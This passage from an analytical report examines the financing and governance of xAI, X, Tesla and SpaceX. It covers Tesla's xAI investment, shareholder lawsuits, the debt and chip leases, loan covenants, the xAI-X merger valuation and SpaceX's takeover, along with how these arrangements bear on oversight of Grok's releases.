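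That is a good argument for the framework agreement but a weaker one for buying shares. Tesla was already using Grok without owning any of xAI, and companies often license each other's software. A stake would help if xAI gave its shareholders better terms or earlier access, or if Tesla expected the shares to rise. They did rise, and after the takeover Tesla's purchase became nearly 19 million SpaceX shares, worth about $2.6 billion at the June offering price.

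Tesla also sells to xAI. In 2025 it received $430.1 million from xAI, mainly for Megapacks, the large batteries that help steady a data centre's power supply, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*. Tesla paid xAI only about $4 million under their other agreements. Invezz, drawing on SpaceX's filing, put xAI's spending on Megapacks at roughly $506 million. The figures may differ because the two companies recorded the same orders at different times. Some of Tesla's $2 billion investment could have come back to it as battery sales, but recovering the full amount at the rate Tesla reported for 2025 would have taken more than four years. Tesla's investment was therefore much less closely tied to its sales than Nvidia's was.

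As a customer, Tesla has a reason to care about safety that Nvidia lacks. If Grok gives a driver dangerous advice or says something abusive to a child in the back seat, people will blame Tesla as well as xAI. Tesla could refuse to install a new version of Grok until it had seen test results, and the framework agreement would have been a natural place to include that condition. But Musk, as Tesla's chief executive, would have to enforce it, and he also controls xAI.

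### Who reviewed the deal

Critics objected that Musk was on both sides of Tesla's investment in xAI. Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026) added that Tesla made the investment while its shareholders were suing Musk for founding xAI.

Tesla replied that it had invested on market terms that other investors in the round had already accepted. It also said it had reviewed the deal in line with the board's legal duties and its policy on related-party transactions, according to *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Comes With A Big Pivot* (Chowdhry, 2026). A related party is someone like Musk, whose position at the company could influence a deal in which he has a personal interest. Under the policy, the board's audit committee must approve any such deal worth more than $120,000. The committee considers, among other things, the size of the person's interest and whether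 an unconnected company would have offered terms at least as good.

Tesla has a strong case that it paid a fair price. xAI had announced the completion of the round ten days before Tesla signed, and Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority and others had already agreed to pay $75.46 a share, so Musk did not have to invent a price for Tesla. It is harder to judge whether Tesla should have bought the stock at all, because other investors' willingness to pay that price does not show that a car maker had a good use for the stock.

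The reviewers' independence can also be disputed. In April 2026, the audit committee's members were Robyn Denholm, Joe Gebbia, Jack Hartung and James Murdoch. Tesla's board considers all of them independent, as it does every director except Musk and his brother Kimbal. It also disclosed that Gebbia, Hartung and Murdoch, or funds connected with them, had minority investments in companies or funds with ties to other Tesla directors or to Tesla itself. The board decided that none of these investments was large enough to affect their judgment. Tesla did not name the investments, so shareholders cannot check that conclusion. Ira Ehrenpreis, a Tesla director who is not on the audit committee, also sits on SpaceX's board.

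SpaceX has made a similar defence of its dealings with Musk's other companies. *SpaceX Filing Reveals How Elon Musk's Companies Pay Each Other* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged possible conflicts of interest in its prospectus but maintained that the arrangements ultimately benefit investors. A deal can involve a conflict of interest and still benefit investors. Tesla's investment may have been a good one, even though the process behind it would not have stopped a bad one.

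### The lawsuits over xAI's founding

In 2024, well before the investment, Tesla shareholders filed derivative suits. Shareholders bring such suits on a company's behalf, and any money recovered normally goes to the company. The suits claim, among other things, that Musk improperly steered AI staff and hardware from Tesla to xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Cases in Delaware to Be Reassigned After Bias Alleged*. Directors and executives owe their company a duty of loyalty, which generally forbids them from taking its business opportunities for themselves. If the shareholders are right, Tesla paid $2 billion for less than 1% of a business in which it should have had a much larger stake from the start.

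So far the courts have mostly dealt with where the cases belong. The shareholders sued in Delaware just before Tesla moved its legal home from there to Texas. In early April 2026 the Delaware judge, Kathaleen McCormick, gave up the cases after Musk accused her of bias, which she denied. Her replacement, Bonnie David, dismissed them on 13 April without deciding whether Musk had taken anything from Tesla. Tesla's shareholders had approved a bylaw requiring derivative suits to be brought in Texas, and David would not "second-guess" their choice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026).

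The move could end the case. Texas now allows companies to limit derivative suits to investors who own at least 3% of the shares, and at Tesla only Musk qualifies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). Tesla's filing also lists BlackRock with 5.0%, based on figures from January 2024, but an index fund manager is unlikely to sue. At mid-2025 prices, a 3% stake would have cost more than $26 billion.

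Lawyers disagree about whether the 3% threshold applies to these suits. Tesla accepts that Delaware law governs the claims themselves, but a Texas court would use its own procedures, and it is unclear whether the 3% rule counts as procedure. Christine Hurt, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, said the shareholders probably could not have foreseen the rule when they sued. The shareholders appealed to Delaware's Supreme Court on 13 May 2026 to revive the cases there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026).

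## What xAI and X borrowed

Shareholders supplied only part of the money behind xAI. By the end of 2025, the AI business owed about $22 billion, more than half of it left over from Musk's purchase of Twitter. Lenders have no votes, but a company must pay them before it pays any shareholder, and a loan contract can restrict what the borrower does until the debt is repaid.

The table comes from the notes to the accounts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The benchmark rate is SOFR, which is based on overnight borrowing in dollars.

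| Debt at the end of 2025 | Amount owed | Interest rate | Borrower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term loan from 2022 | $6.5 billion | Benchmark plus 6.5 points | X |
| Term loan from 2025 | $6.0 billion | 9.5% | X |
| Secured notes | $3.0 billion | 12.5% | xAI |
| Fixed-rate loan | $1.0 billion | 12.5% | xAI |
| Floating-rate loan | $1.0 billion | Benchmark plus 7.25 points | xAI |
| Chip lease from Valor | $4.5 billion | Not published | An xAI subsidiary |

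SpaceX itself had borrowed almost nothing. It had a $1.5 billion credit line from its banks and did not use it in 2025.

### The loans that bought Twitter

A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley financed the Twitter deal. In October 2022 X Corp., the company that runs the social network, took out a $6.7 billion term loan and two bridge loans of $3 billion each. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt. The three loans total $12.7 billion, or $13.2 billion with an unused $500 million credit line, so the $13 billion figure in Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* is about right.

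Banks that finance a takeover normally sell the loans to investors soon afterwards. These banks could not find buyers for years and finally sold the debt in 2025, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. The sale moved the risk that X would stop paying from the banks to the investors who bought the loans.

In February and April 2025, X borrowed $5.97 billion at 9.5% to pay off the bridge loans, one of which could have carried a rate as high as 13%. X did not reduce the debt during this period.

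Both term loans were secured by nearly everything X owned, so the lenders could take those assets if the borrower defaulted. The accounts valued the assets at $42.1 billion, though a hurried sale of a struggling social network would probably have raised much less. The lenders were owed $12.5 billion and would have been repaid before X's shareholders, so the assets could have lost about 70% of their stated value before the lenders lost anything.

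### xAI's own borrowing in 2025

In June 2025, three months after it acquired X, xAI borrowed $5 billion for itself. Fortune (2025) reported that Morgan Stanley began offering the debt on 2 June and gave investors until 17 June to commit. The money was for "general corporate purposes", so xAI could spend it on almost anything.

Morgan Stanley described the lenders only as prominent global debt investors. According to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI raises $5 billion each in fresh debt and equity* (2025), the bank said they had offered more than xAI wanted to borrow, although an earlier report had described demand as tepid. Both may be true, because a borrower can attract more lenders by offering better terms, and 12.5% is a very high rate for a large company.

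The loans gave lenders a first claim on the collateral, according to *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*, a note by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks. SpaceX does not list the assets pledged, but it names the companies that guaranteed the debt. These included several xAI subsidiaries, among them CTC Property, which has a data centre campus, but not X Corp. If xAI had failed, its lenders could have pursued xAI and the guarantors, while X's lenders would have kept their claim on the social network.

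### What the interest cost

The $3 billion of notes carried a fixed rate of 12.5%, so the yearly interest was:

$3 billion × 0.125 = $375 million

xAI owed half of this every January and July. The AI segment's revenue in 2025 was $3.2 billion, so the interest on these notes alone would take up nearly 12% of a year's revenue. It would also come on top of the $6.4 billion operating loss, which leaves out interest.

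The yearly cost rises to about $2.0 billion, or 63% of revenue, when X and xAI's other loans are included at the effective rates SpaceX reports. Effective rates include upfront fees spread over the life of a loan, so the cash payments would have been somewhat smaller.

The AI segment's results were getting worse as these debts grew:

| AI segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
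| Operating loss | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Capital spending | $0.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion |

Most of the 2023 loss came from writing down the value of the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the network. The 2025 loss came more from AI, as research and development costs rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion, mainly because of ageing chips and rented computing power. But almost all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X, through advertising, subscriptions and data sales.

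A lender would exclude depreciation on chips when judging whether xAI could pay its interest, because depreciation uses no cash that year. But even without depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring costs, the segment lost $1.2 billion in 2025. It could not pay interest from its earnings, so xAI's lenders also depended on the next funding round going well.

Debt can push a company to release a product early, because the company owes interest even while the product earns nothing. For xAI, interest probably added little to the pressure from its other costs. Interest on the notes was about $31 million a month, while the AI segment's operating loss averaged $530 million a month.

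### The chip leases

xAI also raised money through its chips. In this kind of deal, a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold certain assets, raises money from lenders and shareholders, buys the chips and rents them to the AI developer. The rent repays the lenders. If the developer stops paying, the vehicle can take the chips back and rent or sell them to someone else. Its shareholders lose money first, and its lenders lose money if the chips and any guarantees do not cover the debt.

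A developer may prefer this to an ordinary loan because the vehicle, rather than the developer, owes the debt. Meta raised about $60 billion for data centres in October 2025, and half of that money would not appear as debt on its balance sheet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025).

xAI's version ended up on the balance sheet anyway. CTC signed its first lease with Valor on 12 October 2025. The accountants treated it as a failed sale and leaseback, which means that CTC kept too much of the benefit and risk of owning the hardware for the deal to count as a sale. SpaceX therefore records the money from Valor as a loan of $4.5 billion. That was about half of the increase in SpaceX's debt in 2025, which Pau and Weinberg of The Information put at roughly $9 billion.

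X.AI Corp., xAI's main company, guaranteed some of CTC's obligations under the first lease. If CTC had stopped paying, Valor could have claimed money from X.AI Corp. as well as taking back the chips. The guarantee may not have covered the whole debt, and SpaceX's notes do not list Valor's lenders, so it is unclear how Valor, its clients and any bank lenders would have divided a loss.

A second lease added $5.4 billion of debt in early 2026. CTC signed a third in April, with payments of $6.6 billion over five years. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX recorded $186 million of interest on its debt to Valor.

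### How SpaceX replaced the debt

When SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, it immediately breached the terms of its bank credit line, which limited how much debt its subsidiaries could carry. The debt that xAI and X brought put SpaceX over that limit. SpaceX called this a technical default. It had not missed a payment, and it owed nothing on the credit line. The banks waived the breach a month later, when SpaceX refinanced the debt.

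The new money was a $20 billion bridge loan. Goldman Sachs led the lenders, which also included Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, according to Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan*. SpaceX used the loan to pay off all five X and xAI loans and notes in the first table. The Valor leases stayed in place, along with $27 million of bonds that Twitter had issued before Musk bought it.

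Repaying the debt early cost SpaceX $1.16 billion in penalties, of which $518 million went to holders of xAI's 12.5% notes. Including interest, those holders earned about 26% on their money in a little over eight months. They had lent to a company with heavy losses and weak revenue, and they earned this high return because SpaceX bought it.

The bridge loan cost 4.58% a year at the end of March, or $916 million on $20 billion. That was less than half the estimated cost of the old loans, although the new loan was larger. The loan was unsecured, but the lenders had a claim on SpaceX, whose Starlink business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. X Corp., X.AI LLC and CTC guaranteed it. The risk had moved from lenders who depended on X or xAI for repayment to SpaceX's lenders and shareholders.

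The takeover gave lenders less reason to restrain xAI. Before it, they had to consider whether xAI could survive a scandal or a ban, whereas afterwards they could mostly consider Starlink's business. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) similarly contrasted SpaceX's profitable businesses with xAI, which had large debts and faced growing regulatory scrutiny over sexualised images.

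#### The bonds of June 2026

SpaceX had until September 2027 to repay the bridge loan and could extend the deadline by six months. The contract also required it to use money from its share offering to pay down any remaining balance within six months of receiving that money. Less than two weeks after pricing its shares, SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds to replace the loan, so it could use the cash from the offering for other purposes.

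Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* that investors placed $89 billion of orders for the bonds. All three major rating agencies had put SpaceX in the BBB tier, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026). That is the lowest tier of investment grade, which covers borrowers that agencies consider fairly safe. The bonds pay 5.35% to 6.65% interest, about half the rate xAI had paid a year earlier.

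#### The $44 billion chip deal

SpaceX then returned to chip leasing on a much larger scale. In November 2026, Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Apollo arranged about $44 billion of notes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips for SpaceX's data centres, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). An Apollo affiliate will buy the hardware and lease it to SpaceX, and the leases are expected to start in the first half of 2027. BlackRock, clients of the investment firm KKR, and Goldman Sachs' asset management arm made the anchor commitments. BlackRock had also bought xAI shares in 2024, so it now has money in both the equity and the chip debt.

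The notes come in senior and subordinated classes. If the rent and the chips don't cover the full debt, holders of the subordinated notes lose money first. In October, *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported expected rates of about 7.75% on a safer portion backed by chips and 8.3% on the lowest-rated portion. At 7.75%, interest on $44 billion would be $3.4 billion a year, more than the AI segment's revenue in 2025.

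DiMauro and Hoffman linked the higher rates to growing nervousness about AI. Lenders worried that the industry as a whole might not earn back its spending, which is a separate concern from Grok's safety.

### What the contracts forbid

A promise in a loan contract is called a covenant. If the borrower breaks one, the lenders can usually demand early repayment or refuse to lend more, though they often agree to a waiver in return for a fee or stricter terms. SpaceX summarises the covenants of the $20 billion bridge loan in more detail than those of any other debt. They restricted:

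- pledging assets to other lenders
- borrowing by subsidiaries
- selling Starlink's assets or other major businesses outside the group
- changing the nature of SpaceX's business
- total debt, measured against earnings

SpaceX also had to send its lenders regular reports. The summary does not mention a limit on dividends, although such limits are common in riskier debt. X's 2022 loan could require the company to hand over part of its surplus cash and the proceeds of some asset sales. SpaceX reports that the covenants on xAI's own notes and loans were met but does not describe them.

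None of the published covenants covers the testing or release of a model. The closest one restricts changes to the nature of the business, and might have stopped SpaceX from abandoning AI altogether. Neither releasing Grok without adequate tests nor delaying it for six months would have changed the nature of the business.

Loan contracts commonly require the borrower to obey the law and to tell lenders about serious lawsuits. If SpaceX's unpublished covenants include such terms, lenders might be able to call a default over a release that broke the law badly enough to threaten the company's finances. But they could act only after the harm, and most would probably waive the default if SpaceX was still making its loan payments.

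#### The debt limit

The covenant most clearly linked to xAI's conduct limits total debt. At the end of each quarter, SpaceX's debt, minus 85% of its unrestricted cash, could not exceed 3.75 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs. The limit rose to 4.25 times for a year after a large acquisition.

A rough calculation for the end of March 2026 goes as follows:

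1. SpaceX owed $30.3 billion, including leases it counted as debt.
2. It had $15.9 billion in cash, and 85% of that is $13.5 billion, which leaves net debt of $16.8 billion.
3. Its adjusted earnings over the previous 12 months were about $6.0 billion.
4. The ratio was therefore about 2.8.

The loan contract may define earnings differently, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A one-off $1 billion fine, counted as both lost cash and a cost, would have raised the ratio to about 3.5. A lasting drop of $1.5 billion in yearly earnings would have raised it to 3.75. That drop equals nearly half of the AI segment's revenue, so a ban on Grok in one country would not have reduced earnings that much, but a ban on both Grok and X across Europe might have come close.

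SpaceX has repaid the bridge loan, but its bank credit line, which it enlarged to $5 billion in May 2026, has the same 3.75 limit. The limit probably matters less now because, with $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, SpaceX could subtract $43.6 billion from its debt before calculating the ratio. The new chip leases could bring the ratio closer to the limit in 2027 if they count as debt under the contract.

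### Fines, bans and lost advertisers

Lenders have a reason to care about safety even without a safety covenant. However successful Grok becomes, a lender gets back only the loan plus interest, but it can lose most of the loan if something goes badly wrong. A shareholder may accept a small risk of disaster for a chance of multiplying their money. So lenders have more reason than shareholders to want caution, at least about harms that would cost the borrower money.

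The fines so far have been too small to cause concern. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, xAI and Musk €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act, a little over a third of one year's interest on xAI's notes. The case concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. They have challenged the decision in court.

Lawsuits could cost more. Two proposed class actions and a case by the city of Baltimore accuse xAI of letting Grok create sexualised images of people without their consent. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for probable litigation losses by the end of 2025, before these three cases were filed. It says it will defend itself vigorously.

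X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 because advertisers left, a loss more than four times the European fine. This suggests that customers can do more damage than regulators. If Grok's behaviour drove advertisers away on that scale again, a lender that depended on X alone would have good reason to object.

Lenders showed little sign of seeing xAI's conduct as a serious threat. At the end of 2025, SpaceX estimated the market value of xAI's notes at about 6% more than xAI owed on them. The lawsuits over Grok's images began in January, and Morgan Stanley told lenders after the February takeover that they would be repaid in full, so those lenders had only a few weeks to worry about the images.

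Owners of chips can also find other users for them. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for a monthly fee until May 2029, although either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If regulators banned Grok, SpaceX could rent more of its chips to other AI companies and keep paying its own leases. A general collapse in demand for AI computing would endanger those lenders much more than a ban on one model.

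## The merger of xAI and X

On 28 March 2025, Musk announced on X that xAI had acquired X in an all-stock deal. Shareholders of both companies swapped their shares for shares in a new parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. The deal gave the investors who had funded the 2022 purchase of Twitter a direct stake in an AI developer, while xAI's investors became part-owners of a social network with heavy debts.

### The price

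Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Sullivan & Cromwell's *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025), a notice from the law firm that worked on the deal, gives the same figures. Musk started from a value for X's whole business and took off what it owed:

$45 billion − $12 billion = $33 billion

X's shareholders would then own this much of the combined company:

$33 billion ÷ ($33 billion + $80 billion) = 29.2%

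The debt figure was slightly low. According to SpaceX, X owed about $12.6 billion at the end of 2024, but using that number would have lowered the 29.2% by less than half a percentage point.

X already owned part of xAI before the merger. Davis (2025), in *All in the Family*, an analysis for the valuation firm Mercer Capital, put this stake at about 12% after xAI's later funding rounds. At Musk's valuation of xAI, the stake was worth $9.6 billion, which leaves $23.4 billion for X's own business. The widely quoted total of $113 billion therefore counts $9.6 billion twice. X received no new shares for its xAI preferred stock, so at Musk's valuations its shareholders would have ended up with about 32% of a company worth about $103 billion.

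Outsiders could not check the split at the time. *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* (Ortutay, 2025) pointed out that both companies were private and did not have to disclose their finances. Davis did not know the exchange ratio, the number of new shares given for each old one. SpaceX published the ratio a year later. Each X share had become 2.776 shares of the new parent, and each xAI share had become one. The ratio alone does not confirm the 29%, which also depends on how many X shares existed.

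### What happened to a Twitter investor's money

Fidelity was one of the investors that backed Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Suppose one of its funds put in $100 million. Musk paid $44 billion, of which banks lent about $12.7 billion, so shareholders supplied roughly $31.3 billion.

By late 2024, Fidelity valued X at $12 billion, according to TechSpot. This figure probably comes from applying Fidelity's percentage markdown to the original $44 billion. On that basis, the fund's $100 million had shrunk to about $27 million. Revenue had also fallen, from $5.1 billion at Twitter in 2021 to $2.6 billion in 2024 at SpaceX's AI segment, which then consisted almost entirely of X.

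In early 2025, X raised about $1 billion from investors, including Musk, at a valuation of $32 billion before the new money. The merger used the same valuation, which brought the value of the fund's stake back to slightly more than the fund had paid.

| Date | Basis | Approximate value of the stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Purchase of Twitter | $100 million |
| Late 2024 | Fidelity's markdown | $27 million |
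| March 2025 | Merger with xAI | $102 million |
| Mid-2025 | Price of xAI's Series D | $110 million |
| June 2026 | SpaceX's offering price | $290 million |

The last two rows assume that the fund kept its shares and that xAI had about 2.4 billion shares before the merger. Each xAI share would then be worth about $34 at Musk's valuation.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk Says He Has Sold X to His A.I. Start-Up xAI* (2025) described $33 billion as a drop from the $44 billion Musk had paid, but only the $44 billion includes debt. With debt included, the new figure is $45 billion. *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, a Reuters report by Bensinger, says Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought the $1 billion difference was no coincidence. If Luria was right, Musk may have chosen a valuation that spared Twitter's backers a loss.

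### Who set the values and who approved the deal

Morgan Stanley, which had led the lenders for Musk's purchase of Twitter and later invested in xAI, was the only bank involved and advised both companies. Sullivan & Cromwell represented xAI, X and Musk. In October 2025, Musk made Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley executive who had helped him buy Twitter, chief financial officer of both xAI and X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker CFO of xAI, FT Says* (2025). These ties don't show that the bank favoured either side, but nobody is known to have bargained on behalf of either company's outside investors.

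Davis thought X's value rested mainly on its recent $1 billion round, and xAI's on a plan, reported in February 2025 but not yet carried out, to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $75 billion including the new money. Outside investors had last put money into xAI in December 2024, at a valuation of about $51 billion. Levine (2025), in *X x xAI*, a Bloomberg newsletter, suspected in hindsight that the purpose of X's round had been to justify the merger price.

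A merger usually needs approval from each company's board and from shareholders with a majority of the votes. Musk had that majority at both companies, so his votes were enough unless some investors had a contractual veto. An unnamed xAI investor told Reuters that Musk did not ask investors for approval. Musk told them that the companies had been working together closely and that the deal would integrate Grok further.

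Regulators were not much of an obstacle either. Large acquisitions often wait months for antitrust clearance, but American rules generally exempt deals between companies that the same person already controls.

When a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, lawyers usually recommend that a special committee negotiate it and that the other shareholders vote on it separately. Davis did not know whether xAI or X had set up a committee. Morgan Stanley appeared not to have issued a fairness opinion, a formal letter stating that the terms are fair to shareholders.

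Musk had been sued over a similar deal, Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company in which he also owned about 22%. Tesla shareholders accused him of using Tesla to rescue his investment in SolarCity. A Delaware court ruled for Musk in 2022 after examining whether the price and the process were fair. xAI and X were both Nevada companies, so their shareholders could not be sure a court would apply the same test.

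By summer 2025, no shareholder of either company had sued over the merger. Davis suggested that they might all have signed an agreement that ruled out lawsuits. Levine argued that people who invest in Musk's private companies trust his decisions and don't much care about corporate formalities, and Techdirt agreed. Both explanations could be right even if investors didn't think the price was fair.

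#### How common control affected the accounts

SpaceX accounted for the merger as a reorganisation of companies under common control, because Musk controlled both xAI and X. In an ordinary takeover, by contrast, the buyer records the assets it acquires at their current value and enters anything it paid above that as goodwill. If it paid too much, it may later have to write down the goodwill and report the loss to shareholders.

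The merger left the assets in the accounts at their old values and created no new goodwill. The accounts therefore provide no test of whether X was worth $33 billion, and an investor who suspected that xAI had overpaid could not rely on a later write-down to confirm it.

### The case for combining the companies

Musk wrote that the two companies' futures were "intertwined" and that they would combine their "data, models, compute, distribution and talent". The main attractions were X's posts, which xAI can use to train Grok or to look up information when answering questions, and X's audience, which Sullivan & Cromwell put at more than 600 million active users.

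xAI already had both of these before the merger. Davis described X's original stake in xAI as payment for access to its data, and X was already offering Grok to its users. Ownership made the arrangement permanent. xAI no longer had to worry that X would raise its price, run out of money or sell the same data to a competitor, and it could refuse to let competitors use the posts. The two companies could also share staff and computers without working out what each owed the other.

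A long, exclusive licence would have secured most of these advantages without $12 billion of debt. Musk's control of both companies also made it unlikely that X would cut xAI off. The business case explains why a merger was convenient, but not its price.

Levine gave a simpler explanation for why xAI and Twitter had been separate companies. In 2023, Twitter was losing advertisers and its banks could not sell its debt, so it was poorly placed to raise money or hire AI researchers. A new company could do both, and once xAI was valuable enough, it could buy the older business.

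### Did xAI's investors rescue X's?

*Elon Musk just had his own Liberation Day*, a newspaper column, argued that the merger diluted xAI's investors to buy a struggling business at an inflated value.

X's results partly support the critics. Its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $1.2 billion in 2024, after generous adjustments. Musk's valuation of X, including debt but excluding its stake in xAI, was $35.4 billion, or about 30 times those earnings. He had paid roughly the same multiple for Twitter in 2022, a purchase that Davis called overpriced.

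Advertising was also below plan. Pixel Envy's *Elon Musk Gives Himself a Handshake* quoted a New York Times report on an internal email, which showed that X had served $91 million of advertising by 3 March against a first-quarter target of $153 million. At that pace, X would have missed the target by about 14%, a moderate shortfall. The target looks too small to cover all of X's advertising.

Because the deal used only shares, a high value for X did not by itself hurt xAI's investors. They lost out only if Musk overvalued X by more than he overvalued xAI. The split looks quite different depending on which prices one believes:

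| Prices used | X | xAI | Share for X's holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk's values | $33 billion | $80 billion | 29% |
| Musk's value for X, xAI's December 2024 price | $33 billion | $51 billion | 39% |
| Fidelity's markdown for X, xAI's December 2024 price | $12 billion | $51 billion | 19% |

On the second row's figures, xAI's investors seem to have got a good deal, but on the third row's they seem to have given away about a tenth of the combined company. The third row probably values X too low. X's 250 million xAI shares were worth $5.4 billion at the December price, so a $12 billion valuation leaves very little for a network that was earning money again and winning back some advertisers. Still, the third row supports the critics, and it is the only one in which Musk neither set a price nor helped to pay it.

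#### How much the two groups overlapped

Fidelity, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Vy Capital and Kingdom Holding owned shares in both companies. If an investor owned the same percentage of each, the price made no difference, because it gained on its X shares whatever it lost on its xAI shares. But the percentages differed, and some investors owned shares in only one company. Davis cited one database that listed four shareholders for X and 57 for xAI. Nvidia and AMD, for example, had invested in xAI in December 2024 but are not known to have backed the Twitter deal.

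If xAI was worth the full $80 billion but X was worth only $12 billion after debt, the combined company would be worth $92 billion, leaving aside X's stake in xAI. X's holders would own 29.2% of it, worth $26.9 billion, and would gain $14.9 billion at the expense of xAI's holders.

| Investor's holdings | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- |
| 1% of X only | Gain of $149 million |
| 1% of both | None |
| 1% of xAI only | Loss of $149 million |
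| 4% of X and 2.2% of xAI | Gain of about $270 million |

The last row roughly matches Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding. The prince said on X that he had requested the merger and expected it to bring the value of their investments to between $4 billion and $5 billion. His request may have influenced Musk, who also had his own reasons to want the deal. One of xAI's largest outside investors therefore stood to gain even if xAI overpaid. So did Musk, if he owned a larger percentage of X than of xAI.

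Investors probably stayed silent largely because many of those best placed to object had money in both companies. But the overlap was less complete than it can look, because firms such as Fidelity and Andreessen Horowitz invest through separate funds with different clients. If one fund held X and another held xAI, the firm could break even while some of its clients lost money to others.

xAI's rising share price made the question less urgent. The *Liberation Day* column predicted that investors were unlikely to complain unless xAI's next valuation was well below $113 billion. A few months later, buyers of the Series D paid $36.56 a share, about 8% above the estimated merger price of $34. Most of that money came from buyers other than SpaceX. xAI's investors therefore made money after the merger, but later share prices can't show whether they would have made more without X.

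### One owner for the model and the network

After the merger, the company that built Grok also owned the network where many of Grok's answers appeared. While the companies were separate, X could in principle have refused a new version of Grok until xAI had tested it further, or suspended Grok's account after abusive posts. An independent network might have done so to protect its advertising, but Musk already controlled both companies, so the merger removed a mostly theoretical check.

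The merger gave xAI's investors a stronger financial reason to care about what Grok published. If Grok's posts had driven advertisers away from X in 2024, X's shareholders would have borne most of the loss, while an investor that owned only xAI would have lost little. From March 2025, the same shareholders owned both businesses. However, a year of lost advertising could still look small beside the possible gains from AI.

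X and xAI remained separate legal entities under the new parent, so people harmed by Grok can still sue either or both. Baltimore's lawsuit over sexualised images names X Corp., xAI's companies and SpaceX. The two proposed class actions name only xAI's companies.

Training Grok on X's posts without filtering them can also put one version's false claims or abusive language into the next version's training data. SpaceX's count of daily posts includes interactions with Grok and may include other AI-written text. xAI was already using X's posts before the merger, but common ownership should make the problem easier to fix, because one company can track which posts Grok wrote and see which ones users report.

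The merger also made some investor requests harder to grant. A fund that wanted Grok kept off X until it had passed outside tests would now be asking the company to withhold its own product from its own users. The fund could also no longer invest in the AI developer without investing in the social network, because buying shares in the new parent meant investing in both.

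## SpaceX's takeover of xAI and its stock market listing

SpaceX bought xAI ten months after xAI bought X. The companies signed the contract on 31 January 2026 and completed the takeover two days later. The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to TaxProf Blog. SpaceX paid mainly in its own shares, which left xAI's investors with a minority stake in the combined company. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026.

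### What xAI's shareholders received

SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract for the takeover, set the exchange ratio at 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. It priced a SpaceX share at $526.59, so an xAI share was worth:

0.1433 × $526.59 = $75.46

Series E investors had agreed to pay this same price in December, so they got their money back in SpaceX stock. SpaceX split its shares five for one in May 2026, which turned each original xAI share into 0.7165 of a SpaceX share and lowered the equivalent takeover price to $105.32 per SpaceX share.

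At the agreed values, xAI's holders received this much of the combined company:

$250 billion ÷ ($1,000 billion + $250 billion) = 20%

Outside investors had recently paid the xAI price, which is some evidence that it was reasonable. The contract gives no basis for the SpaceX price. The division of the combined company between the two sets of shareholders depended on both prices. If SpaceX was really worth $1.5 trillion, the combined company was worth $1.75 trillion, and xAI's holders received $350 billion of it for a business worth $250 billion. SpaceX's existing investors would have lost the $100 billion difference. As in the X merger, the accounting followed the rules for companies under common control, so SpaceX's accounts cannot be used to check the $250 billion figure.

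Only current and former xAI employees, contractors, consultants and directors, excluding Musk and his trust, could choose cash instead of SpaceX stock. The contract set the cash price at $75.46 a share and gave those eligible until 27 February to decide. For example, an engineer with 10,000 unrestricted shares could receive either $754,600 in cash or SpaceX stock that would be worth about $967,000 at the June offering price.

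Investment funds did not get this choice. Their one alternative under Nevada law was to withhold consent and demand the "fair value" of their shares in cash. The two sides would have to agree on that value or ask a court to set it, and the court could choose a figure below $75.46.

Some investors had committed to buy another 35 million Series E shares in xAI, worth about $2.65 billion, but had not yet paid for them. Most of these shares were for Tesla. The contract converted the commitments into rights to buy SpaceX stock at the same ratio.

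### Why xAI remained a separate subsidiary

The takeover had two steps:

1. A new SpaceX subsidiary merged into xAI's parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., which survived and now belonged to SpaceX.
2. X.AI Holdings Corp. then merged into a second new subsidiary, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

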